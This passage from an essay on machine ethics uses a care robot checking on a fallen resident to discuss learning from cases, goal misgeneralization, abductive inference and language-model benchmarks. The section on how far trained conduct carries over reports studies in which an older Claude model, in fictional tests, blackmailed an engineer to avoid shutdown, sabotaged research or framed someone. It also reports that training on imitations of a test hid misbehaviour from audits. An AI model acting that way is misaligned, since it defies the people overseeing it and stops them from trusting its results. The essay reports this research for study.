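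MedEthEx also learned from situations that people had already turned into three pairs of numbers. Its designers had decided that only three duties mattered, so it could not have learned an exception that depended on anything else. The Andersons' later system, GenEth, uses cases on which ethicists agree to find the relevant features and duties, and then derives a principle to balance them. It could still miss a feature that made no difference in any of those cases.

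Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, criticize the Andersons' scores. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison because doing so will benefit 10,000 shareholders. They argue that to forbid this, the designers would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001, though −2 would do if there were only one shareholder. This is a good objection to a system that adds up scores, but MedEthEx doesn't add them up. Its first clause upholds a fully autonomous refusal whatever the scores for harm and benefit. Their other criticism is harder to answer. The Andersons want a machine to make no choice where ethicists disagree, and Hooker and Kim reply that not choosing is also a choice, as it would be for a robot waiting outside a bedroom.

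### Learning without stated principles

In 2006, the philosopher Marcello Guarini took a bottom-up approach, training neural networks to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable without giving them any moral principles. He was following up Dancy's suggestion that neural networks might show how people could judge cases without such principles. Guarini concluded that some such classification is possible without consulting principles, but that principles best explain how people reclassify a case after changing their minds.

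A network might therefore learn to sort the care robot's bedroom entries quite well and still give its designers little help in correcting it. If a nurse thinks the robot was wrong to enter one room, MedEthEx can show her which clause was responsible. With a network, she can add the corrected case to the training data, but that case won't show her which other verdicts will change.

### From what people judge to what ought to be done

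All these systems learn from human judgments. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that no amount of such learning can establish what ought to be done. They adopt the philosopher Daniel Singer's principle that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) illustrates the mistake with an inference from "few people tell the truth" to "not telling the truth is ethical". Kim and colleagues' main example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot designed to learn conversation from Twitter users, which began to repeat their racist and misogynistic remarks.

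A designer could link the facts to a moral conclusion by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that the premise makes this link, but they ask what justifies it. They don't think learning only from experts would help either, and they cite research in which professional ethicists' judgments were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's. In their own design, every "ought" comes from principles that philosophers have defended independently, and machine learning only checks the facts to which the principles apply.

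Their point about logic is correct, but it is a weaker objection to learning from cases than it seems. "It was wrong to enter that room" is already a normative statement. If a nurse makes a thousand such statements and they are true, inferring a general rule from them is ordinary induction and requires no step from "is" to "ought". Strictly speaking, the robot receives only the fact that the nurse chose the label "wrong", so the designer also needs the premise that nurses are usually right about such things. There is reason to believe this in a care home, because nurses know the residents, can explain their verdicts and correct one another's mistakes.

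A designer who writes principles needs a similar premise to explain why they deserve trust, and philosophers often test principles against judgments about cases. Kim and colleagues concede that bottom-up learning does not automatically involve the fallacy, particularly if ethical principles validate the learned norms. Their objection is strongest against a robot that learns from what carers do instead of what they judge to be right. For example, if half the carers knock and walk in without waiting for an answer, that is no reason to think they should.

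### When two goals fit the same training

Even perfect labels would leave a further ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent whose training labels are always correct. The agent might learn to give the correct answer or the answer that the human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal throughout training, so training cannot determine which one the agent learns. The policies give different answers when the engineer would be mistaken. Similarly, a care robot that had learned to do what the night nurse would approve of would behave differently from one that had learned to do what is good for residents, once it noticed something that the nurse could not see.

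Researchers call the result goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in new circumstances but pursues an unintended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies this in simple simulated tasks, such as mazes with cheese in the corner. If the cheese is always in the corner, no score can show whether the agent is looking for cheese or for corners. In the mazes, every training method produced agents that did well on levels where the two goals coincide. On levels that separated the goals, some agents failed at the intended goal but still did well at the other, so they were not simply confused. The paper proposes concentrating training on levels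 where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This can help only if the designer's pool of levels includes some that separate the goals. Someone would have to think of the fall before the care robot could practice on it.

Developers often train a system for one purpose and then for another, which makes its eventual goal even harder to predict. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this in toy agents that learn to pursue one object and then another. It proposes that a few hidden variables, modelled on theories of animal learning, could explain how the agents' goals change, but says that researchers still lack a predictive understanding of how such behaviour arises in larger systems.

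### How far trained conduct carries over

Large language models provide the most direct evidence on whether moral training extends to unfamiliar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses misbehavior in Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In fictional tests, an older version sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. The paper compares how often the model misbehaved after training on several kinds of data.

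The first dataset contained about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, and in each one the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Training on these examples reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 per cent. A very different dataset, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, did equally well with 1/28 as much text.

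The advice data also improved the model's results on a separate, broader audit. Training on imitations of the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits, so it made the problem harder to detect. The reasons in the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 per cent when Claude did not first rewrite each answer to match its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

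Goodman's riddle may help explain these results. An example in which an assistant declines to blackmail someone fits both the rule "behave well" and the narrower rule "do not blackmail people in stories like this one". An explanation of why blackmail is wrong fits fewer of these narrow rules. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism, and they warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations.

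Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compares three versions of a small reasoning model. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, one on the same number about AIs that behaved badly, and one on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training. On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the first version did best and the second worst. On tests that resembled ordinary chat, the first two mostly did about equally well, and on tests where the model acted as an agent, the three averages did not differ significantly. On one benchmark, the version trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour.

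OpenAI's experiment does not refute Anthropic's, because it used different documents and a different training process, but it does show that a large supply of good examples is not enough to make good conduct carry over. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report better results for narrower problems. They had AI agents search for ways to train away ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. But each failure already had a public benchmark, so somebody had recognized it and worked out how to measure it.

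In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that the company's attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026). His team now studies how training generalizes and traces the causes of unwanted behaviour by examining what happens inside the model.

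A care home that trained its robot on falls behind bedroom doors should therefore also test it on other kinds of problems, such as a flooded bathroom or a resident who does not want to be resuscitated. It should keep those cases out of the training data, since a robot that has practiced on a test can pass it without learning anything more general.

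## Inferring causes and intentions: the problem of abduction

Many of a robot's rules depend on things that no sensor can detect, whether those rules come from a designer or from training cases. A camera can record a hand lifting a purse out of a drawer, but not whether this is theft or a favor the resident asked for. The robot has to infer theft, consent, deceit and often even harm by finding the best explanation for what it sees and hears.

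In an example from Lin and colleagues, a robot sees a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier and has to infer the surgeon's intention. Under Asimov's First Law, it should stop an enemy in a stolen uniform but not a surgeon removing a bullet. Both explanations fit the raised knife equally well, but other details distinguish them, such as an open medical kit or the soldier's comrades standing by calmly. Lin and colleagues add that somebody would have to update the robot's knowledge regularly.

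A robot may also need to infer why it was given an order. In another of their examples, a criminal has one robot place some dynamite, a second attach a cord and a third light it. If the law forbids only what a robot knows will cause harm, none of the three breaks it. To refuse, a robot would have to wonder why anyone wanted a cord attached to that object.

### Explanations in logic

*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of abduction from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who gave it its logical form, to Peter Lipton, who divided it into two stages, generating a short list of candidate explanations and then selecting the best one. A reasoner who selects the best candidate will still be wrong if the true explanation is not on the list.

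Computer scientists define the task in logic. In the version used by Lagerkvist, Maizia and Schmidt (2025), in *A Fine-Grained Complexity View on Propositional Abduction*, a problem consists of a background theory KB, a set H of hypotheses that the reasoner may assume to be true or false, and a set M of observations. An explanation is a set E of assumptions about the hypotheses in H such that:

1. KB ∧ E is consistent.
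2. KB ∧ E ⊨ M, meaning that the theory and the assumptions together entail the observations.

For the noise behind the bedroom door, the theory might contain "fall ⊃ thud" and "drop ⊃ thud", with "fall" and "drop" as the hypotheses. Either hypothesis explains the thud, and so do both together. If the theory also includes the facts that nobody who is in bed has fallen and that the resident is in bed, then assuming a fall contradicts it, and the only remaining explanation is a dropped object.

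The definition does not rank the explanations that satisfy it. It also requires them to guarantee the observation, though a person can slide to the carpet without a sound. The robot needs probabilities to handle both problems.

### A 15 per cent chance of a fall

Suppose that before the noise, the robot gives a fall a probability of 0.02 and a dropped object a probability of 0.2. A fall would cause a thud like this one 90 per cent of the time, and a dropped object would do so half the time. For simplicity, assume that exactly one of the two caused the noise. The robot multiplies the prior probability of each cause by the probability that it would produce the thud, then divides each product by their sum.

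| | Prior | Chance of such a thud | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 15% |
| Dropped object | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 85% |

A fall is more likely than a dropped object to make such a thud, but people drop things much more often than they fall, so the harmless explanation is the most probable. A robot that accepted this explanation as fact and then consulted its rules would stay in the corridor, ignoring a 15 per cent chance that a woman is lying on the floor.

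The robot should instead keep both probabilities and compare how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose an unnecessary intrusion does 1 unit of harm and leaving a fallen woman without help does L units. The expected harm is 0.15 × L if the robot stays out and 0.85 if it goes in, so going in is better if L is greater than about 5.7. Most people would think lying untreated with a broken hip is far worse than six intrusions, so the robot has a duty to check even though it believes nothing is wrong.

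The robot can begin by knocking. Suppose a woman who has fallen does not answer a knock 70 per cent of the time, and one who has dropped something does not answer 10 per cent of the time. If nobody answers, the probability of a fall rises to 56 per cent, making a fall the best explanation. If she answers, it drops to about 6 per cent.

This arithmetic affects the robot's default rules. The default to help had "suspected fall" as its premise, and somebody has to decide how probable a fall must be to count as suspected. An engineer who sets that threshold at 50 per cent because it seems natural for a fall detector has made a moral decision about how much danger justifies an intrusion.

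The result also depends on what information the robot retrieves. If the resident started taking sleeping tablets this week and this raises her prior probability of a fall to 0.1, the thud makes a fall 47 per cent likely instead of 15. A robot that does not retrieve the note about the tablets will underestimate the probability of a fall, even though its calculation is correct.

### The cost of finding explanations

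Thirty hypotheses can be combined in over a billion ways, and any combination might be the explanation. In 1991 Tom Bylander and colleagues showed that finding the most plausible combination is NP-hard in general, so probably no method is fast in every case. They traced part of the difficulty to hypotheses that exclude one another or cancel one another's effects. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed in 1995 that the logical version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as hard as deciding whether a default theory has an extension.

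Simplifying the background theory seldom makes abduction easier. *Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard* shows that, if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, a fast general method exists only for theories in a very restricted language. Roughly, each statement may relate at most two facts and must give them either the same truth value or opposite ones. This allows "The lamp is on exactly when the switch is up" but not "If she falls, there is a thud", because there can be a thud without a fall.

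Lagerkvist and colleagues nevertheless found some hard cases in which a program can work much faster than by trying every possibility. In one such case, the theory consists of statements that exactly one fact in a group is true. With 30 variables, their method needs about 33,000 steps instead of a billion, ignoring smaller factors. They also show that no such improvement is possible for theories whose statements can each link four or more facts, unless a well-known conjecture about computation is false.

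A designer can avoid most of this computation by having the robot consider only explanations with a single cause, which leaves 30 candidates. The robot would then miss some combinations of causes. If it hears breaking china, it might conclude that a woman has dropped a tray and never consider that she has also fallen.

### Fodor's objection

In his 2000 book *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, Fodor argued that abduction defeats the computational theory of mind, at least in its classical form. *Yes, it does*, a reply to the book, separates the relevance problem in his argument from a second problem about what Fodor called global properties. A sentence has a global property, such as simplicity, only in relation to a larger set of sentences. "She dropped a book" is a simple explanation of the thud if the resident has been rearranging her shelves, but a strained one if she gave all her books away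 last month. The sentence is the same in both cases, and Fodor thought that classical computations respond only to a sentence's own structure.

Pinker replies in *So How Does the Mind Work* that Fodor has attacked a claim that Pinker did not make. The mind can be a computational system, he argues, without being built like a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that mathematicians use to define computation.

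A program can also take other beliefs into account if its input includes them. In the thud calculation, the robot's other knowledge affects the result through the prior probabilities, as it did with the sleeping tablets. This deals with global properties in principle and leaves only the relevance problem.

*Fodor's riddle of abduction* describes the challenge as explaining how abduction can be physical, feasible and reliable at once. It proposes a hybrid in which computation keeps the inferences coherent and association, as in neural networks, retrieves the relevant memories efficiently. This concedes part of Fodor's case, because it treats association as something other than computation. It need not discourage robot designers, since artificial neural networks run on ordinary computers.

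### Choosing and judging by abduction

Some programs for moral reasoning already use abduction, though not always to find explanations. Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* describes a program in which the hypotheses are possible decisions. The program assumes each decision in turn and derives its consequences. It discards any decision that involves intentional killing, then prefers the one that leads to the fewest deaths.

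They tested the program on six trolley problems, and its verdicts matched those of most people in earlier studies. It permits a bystander to turn the trolley toward one man on a side track, but forbids pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. When they put a heavy rock on the footbridge beside the man, the program chose to push the rock.

The program does not infer anyone's intentions. In the bystander case, as Wright pointed out, its rules label the death unintentional. In most other cases, they count a killing as intentional if the heavy thing that stops the trolley is a person. In one case, a man is standing in front of a heavy object on the side track, and the program permits turning the trolley because the object, rather than the man, stops it. It would give the same verdict if the person at the switch had been waiting for a chance to kill him.

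A later program does infer an intention. Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, imagine a jury that knows only that a man died on the track and that someone called Ian was on the bridge above. The jury may also learn whether Ian was running and whether the bridge was slippery, since either would make an accidental push more likely. The program returns a verdict of guilty if the probability of an intentional push is above 0.95 and not guilty if it is below 0.6. Otherwise it returns no verdict, meaning the jury needs more evidence.

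| What the jury knows | Probability that he meant it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| He was running and the bridge was slippery | 0.05 | not guilty |
| The bridge was slippery | 0.29 | not guilty |
| The bridge was not slippery | about 0.8 | none |
| He was not running and the bridge was not slippery | 0.97 | guilty |

The program compares only two explanations, that Ian pushed the man on purpose and that he pushed him without meaning to. On a slippery bridge, the man might have fallen without anyone touching him, but the programmers did not include this possibility. Adjusting the probabilities can't correct the omission because the program divides all of the probability between the two explanations it was given.

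The thresholds suit a court, which would rather free a guilty person than punish an innocent one. A care robot must act on much weaker suspicions of danger. A probability of 15 per cent should lead a court to acquit, but it is high enough that the robot should look into the bedroom. If the robot suspects that a visitor has pushed the resident over, it needs both standards. It should fetch help on a slight suspicion but accuse the visitor only on strong evidence.

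Han and colleagues also use probabilities to choose actions, but one of their examples contains an error. Five people on the track may help one another escape. By the program's figures, each has a 64 per cent chance of dying, so the chance that all five die is 10.7 per cent. The program multiplies this by five and gets about 0.54 deaths. That is less than the one death caused by turning the trolley, so it recommends watching. But this calculation counts only the outcome in which all five die. The expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, which is a strong reason to turn the trolley.

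### Robots that people can deceive

Other people's statements are also evidence that needs explaining. Briggs's robot, which has to protect a red tower of soda cans from its operator, becomes harder to design once it can learn from what the operator says. Briggs imagines three versions:

- GI-1, short for "gullible idiot", assumes that speakers are cooperative and believes everything. The operator says that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, and it knocks the tower down.
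- GI-2 can test its sensors and trusts them over what people say. The operator then says that the owner has given him the red tower, and it knocks the tower down.
- GI/PS-1, which adds "paranoid skeptic", stops believing the operator as soon as he gives an unethical order. This defeats the dishonest operator. But honest users who forget which tower is which can't explain their mistake, because the robot has stopped listening.

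GI-2 fails because sensors can detect color but not ownership. Similarly, when a visitor tells a care robot that the resident has agreed to let him in, the robot's sensors cannot detect that agreement. GI/PS-1 fails at abduction because it always infers malice from a forbidden order, though the order may be a mistake.

According to Briggs, an operator who means to do wrong must know the rule, know that his command will break it, and still want the robot to obey. The robot could test for this intent by pointing out that going straight will knock down the red tower. An operator who had made a mistake would probably apologize and withdraw the command.

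A liar can also apologize and then try another story. As Briggs acknowledges, the robot would use a speaker's statements to judge whether his statements are trustworthy. He suggests building on work by Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac, who studied doctors whose patients may be lying to get painkillers. They propose using abduction to form and test hypotheses about what the patient believes and wants, including ill intent and ignorance. When a visitor says that he has permission, the care robot can more easily ask the resident.

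### Tests of language models

Large language models can suggest explanations that no programmer has listed, so they might supply what Han and colleagues' program lacks. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these models on 27 datasets. On one set of everyday stories, the models averaged 84.5 per cent when choosing between given explanations and 38.2 per cent when proposing their own. The best model chose correctly 94 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Fodor's claim that computers cannot do abduction. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that such models only appear to reason abductively, though for a resident lying on the floor it matters more whether the robot's guess is right.

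The models were poor at revising their conclusions. In one task, they had to name the group behind a cyberattack as evidence arrived over four to six turns. The model gave the same name throughout in 78.5 per cent of 400 trials, and it went from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only seven. A care robot with this habit would conclude that the resident had dropped a book and stick to that conclusion even when she failed to answer the door. Salimi and colleagues used small and mid-sized models with little or no extended reasoning in this task, so the strongest current systems may do better.

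Models may also be slow to suspect bad motives. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave models a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing for services he never provided. When the doctor reported the colleague, four Claude models, including Fable 5.1, rated the doctor's intent to harm him lower than people did. In a similar story about an insurance company employee, 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of people's free-text explanations of the employee's conduct mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1 per cent of those from Google's Gemma 4 12B. Gemma's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent when the story included a grudge.

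One possible explanation is that Gemma detects malice but has learned not to mention it. Wu and Shi tested this by training probes, simple classifiers that read a motive from a model's internal activity. For the doctor's story, the probes found about as little malice as the model's ratings expressed, so the model did not seem to be detecting malice without reporting it. Neither story gives the true motive, so the people may have been too suspicious. Still, a robot built on such a model could resemble GI-1, because a visitor with a grudge is unlikely to mention it.

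Inferring an intention correctly is also not enough if the machine does not act on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examines messages whose senders want recognition and have not asked for feedback. Probes could detect this intention in language models' internal activity even when the sender never stated it, but the models' replies fit it only about 65 per cent of the time. A care robot could similarly infer that a resident wants to be left alone and still open her door.

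## Learned systems in place of written rules

Programmers don't write default rules, frame axioms or lists of hypotheses for language models, yet the models can often tell that, after a thud, it matters whether someone takes blood thinners but not whether the curtains are green. Companies now also use these models to direct robots. The obstacles described so far arise in programs that reason from stored sentences, and trained networks may avoid them or have them in a milder form.

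### How a network weighs what is relevant

A neural network carries out a long series of simple calculations on numbers. Its weights determine how strongly each number affects the next ones. A large language model has billions of these weights. During training, a program repeatedly has the network predict the next word of a text and adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the right word more probable. Whatever the network learns about falls and blood thinners is spread across these weights, so it has no separate sentence about them to look up.

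Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to set how much each earlier word influences the processing of the current one. The network computes a list of numbers called a query for the current word and a list called a key for each earlier word. It multiplies the query and a key entry by entry, adds up the products and rescales the sum to get a score s. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

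share of word i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Suppose the current word is "thud". For simplicity, treat each of four notes in the resident's file as a single word, with invented scores.

| Note | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Takes blood thinners | 3 | 78.3% |
| Has a visitor this evening | 1 | 10.6% |
| Rearranged her shelves | 1 | 10.6% |
| Has green curtains | −2 | 0.5% |

The network mixes information from the notes in these proportions and passes it on. A real model does this many times in each of dozens of layers.

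Dennett's robot R2D1 had to derive an implication before rejecting it as irrelevant. An attention mechanism also scores every note, including the one about the curtains. But giving that note a low score takes some multiplications instead of a proof, and the computer processes all the notes at once.

The scores also change with the task. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the newly exposed shelf matters more. The designer of a classical system would have to specify what is relevant to each job. In a transformer, the words "make tea" or "clean the cupboard" feed into the queries and keys, so the same facts can get different shares of attention without anyone writing a rule.

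### Does the relevance problem disappear?

The argument that learned systems avoid the frame problem starts from the encyclopedia's observation that the problem matters to philosophers largely because they assume thinking is computation over representations. Fodor worried about searching a vast store of beliefs. A network of a given size does the same amount of calculation on a given text however much it has learned, so extra knowledge does not slow it down.

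Dreyfus hoped to find something similar in the brain. He admired the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account, in which past experience leaves an animal with a "repertoire of attractors", stable patterns of brain activity that classify possible responses. A language model's trained weights resemble these attractors in one respect, since past experience directly shapes the response in both cases. But most of the model's experience is of text, which Dreyfus might well have considered too limited.

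In *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) disputed the claim that connectionism, which models the mind as a neural network, could easily manage the frame problem. Networks spread each piece of information over many units, and Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that this method could handle large amounts of information with a complex structure. They also questioned whether the networks of the time would scale up, and concluded that the problem was "no less serious" for connectionism than for classical cognitive science. The encyclopedia cites their paper and a 2010 paper by the philosopher Richard Samuels for the view that the problem arises for networks too.

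Later results count against the doubt about scale. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest. Performing at that level requires handling a good deal of complexly structured information.

Other parts of the relevance problem recur. Attention covers only the text given to the model. A care home's records may run to millions of words, and in a standard transformer the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so ten times as much text needs a hundred times as many comparisons. Designers therefore often use another program to choose which notes to include. If that program searches the file for "thud" or "noise", it may leave out the note about the medication, and the language model then cannot give that note a high score.

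The share a network gives each fact also reflects whatever worked in training, which may not be what is relevant to a duty. A network may have learned to give a resident's written refusal a small share because refusals rarely mattered in its training text. The problem of finding the relevant facts then becomes a problem of induction, because it depends on whether training produced the right weights for this case.

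Fodor's question of when to stop thinking also applies to learned models. Many now write pages of reasoning before they answer, and something has to determine when they stop. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen wrote an average of 13,775 tokens, or word fragments, of reasoning per question, while Gemini 4 Argon wrote 1,838 and was more reliable.

Still, learned systems fail differently from R1D1 and R2D1, which never reached a decision. A network nearly always produces an answer, but that answer may be wrong. People can measure how often this happens.

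### The way to the library

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tests the relevance problem with a single prompt. Acting as a city guide, the model receives ten facts, including a broken-down car, a forecast of light rain, train delays, mimosa in bloom and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. A user wants to go to the library. The model has to identify which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, then suggest a route. The prompt adds that a path near the café is closed and that the user wants to catch a train to a museum afterwards, so the model also has to revise its plan.

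Twelve models, one of them in two versions, each answered five times. GPT-4o graded the answers on six criteria, for a maximum of 60 points. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o itself 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best small open model scored 28, and one scored zero every time.

This is weak evidence. There was only one prompt, no people took the test for comparison, and the grader marked its own answers along with the others, though it didn't know which were whose. Some of the small models gave exactly the same answer five times, so their five trials amount to one. The models are also well behind current ones. The more basic limitation is that the prompt supplies a list of ten facts to sort. R2D1 could sort too, but it failed because of the thousands of implications that nobody had listed. Oka concludes only that some models "may be acquiring" the capacities needed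 for a meaningful response.

The test also leaves out moral relevance. A model could get full marks by leading the user around the unsafe apartment building, because the criteria don't include warning the people inside. For a guide with a duty to prevent harm, that building is the most important item on the list, whether or not it is on the way to the library.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

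In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues published a much larger test that measures models' average performance separately from their consistency. It has 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same kind of reasoning. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

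The usual score is the share of individual answers that are correct. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. The model tries each question six times. If c of those six answers are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions, so one wrong answer among the 24 lowers it from 1 to 5/15, or one third.

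| Model | One answer right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by less than seven points in the first column and by 29 in the second. Refusals to answer, which count as failures, account for about four of those points. All eighteen models scored at least 98.5 per cent when they needed only one right answer out of 16, so they hardly ever lacked the ability altogether.

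Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary easy tasks. But even small error rates add up over many choices. If a care robot made the right choice 98 per cent of the time, faced 50 such choices a day, and its errors were independent, it would get through only 36 per cent of days without a mistake.

When one of the twelve best models failed any question in a family of four, it usually failed only one. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score of 80.5 per cent is only slightly above the 77.4 per cent expected if failures within a family were independent. Success on one question is therefore weak evidence of success on the next variant, and a robot that behaves well at one bedroom door in a trial might not do so at a door with a different handle or a coat hanging on it.

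The failures were also partly systematic. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and different models often failed on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. If a care home used a second model to check the first, both would sometimes make the same mistake.

The study does not establish that people are more reliable than the models. Four people answered each original question once and got 90.8 per cent right, a lower score than the best models got on a single try. They did not answer the questions repeatedly or try the variants.

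About 8 per cent of the wrong answers bear directly on default reasoning. In these, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, although the question contained a changed detail. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition was different. In default logic terms, the premises included the defeater, but the model drew the default conclusion anyway. This happened in under 1 per cent of all answers, but many of the questions, such as the one about the mugs, did not test for this error. A care robot with the same fault might read that a resident falls often and wants nobody coming in, and still treat the thud as an ordinary fall.

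Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects, and partly hidden objects caused repeated errors. Extra reasoning helped little. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 on vision. A robot that sees a pair of feet behind a half-open door would probably gain little from reasoning about them for longer.

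A robot that uses a learned model could at least express doubt and call a nurse. In a study by Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's models hedged in 39 per cent of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14 per cent for Google's and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so a nurse could not yet tell how likely a model was to be wrong when it hedged.

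### Constitutions for robots

In 2009 roboticists explained why they could not build Asimov's laws into robots: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A language model can take rules in English, and a designer can simply put them at the start of its prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call such a set of rules a constitution. They work at Google DeepMind and had models write most of the rules:

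1. A model looks at an ordinary picture from a robot's or a person's camera and proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a small child.
2. An image generator makes the change.
3. The model writes good and bad instructions for a robot in the new scene, and rules that would prevent the bad ones.
4. A further program merges rules from many scenes into one constitution, leaving out duplicates and rules that conflict.

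They also automated the search for exceptions. A model generates a situation that breaks a rule, writes an amendment, and repeats this until it finds no further problem or reaches a set number of rounds. For example, Asimov's First Law seems to forbid life-saving surgery, so an amendment requires the robot to minimize harm instead. A designer who wants to avoid listing exceptions to the bedroom rule could leave much of the work to this process.

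To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether instructions were undesirable and compared its verdicts with people's. They ran each test twice. To imitate a model whose own values have gone wrong, the second prompt also told the model to regard good as bad and bad as good, but to follow its constitution strictly. The table shows the model's agreement with people under some of the constitutions.

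| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended 10 times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| 128 generated rules, amended 10 times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The last constitution has the best average over the two tests, 84.3 per cent, and is about as long as a short novel. Under normal conditions, a two-line constitution based on the idea of a good person did slightly better. The last constitution's long list of exceptions helped most when the model's own judgements of good and bad could not be relied on. Amending a constitution could also make it perform worse, as happened with Asimov's laws. The comparison with no constitution is rough, because the model then had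 to judge whether an instruction was undesirable instead of whether it broke a rule, which Sermanet and colleagues consider a more ambiguous question.

In a live demonstration, a system watching a table through a camera correctly ruled that using a knife on a hand would violate its rule against harming living things. In another scene, it made a familiar kind of mistake and forbade cutting a banana, because a different rule protected fragile items. Its designers surely did not mean that rule to cover bananas, but the wording does not exclude them. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution is perfect and that a robot has to use common sense to interpret its rules. If so, a longer constitution cannot make up for a model's lack of common sense, although it can limit what the model does.

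### From naming a danger to judging an action

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, a follow-up by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), separates recognizing a danger from knowing how an action would affect it. They based 319 written scenarios on American hospital reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her immediately. The model has to name the most likely injury, rate its severity, and say whether the action would remove, reduce or increase the risk, or leave it unchanged.

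GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the right injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average. The best score was 74 per cent for the effect of an action and 66 per cent for the severity of the danger afterwards. Unlike a robot with successor-state axioms, these models could give sensible answers about effects that nobody had listed, but even the best was wrong about an action's effect roughly a quarter of the time.

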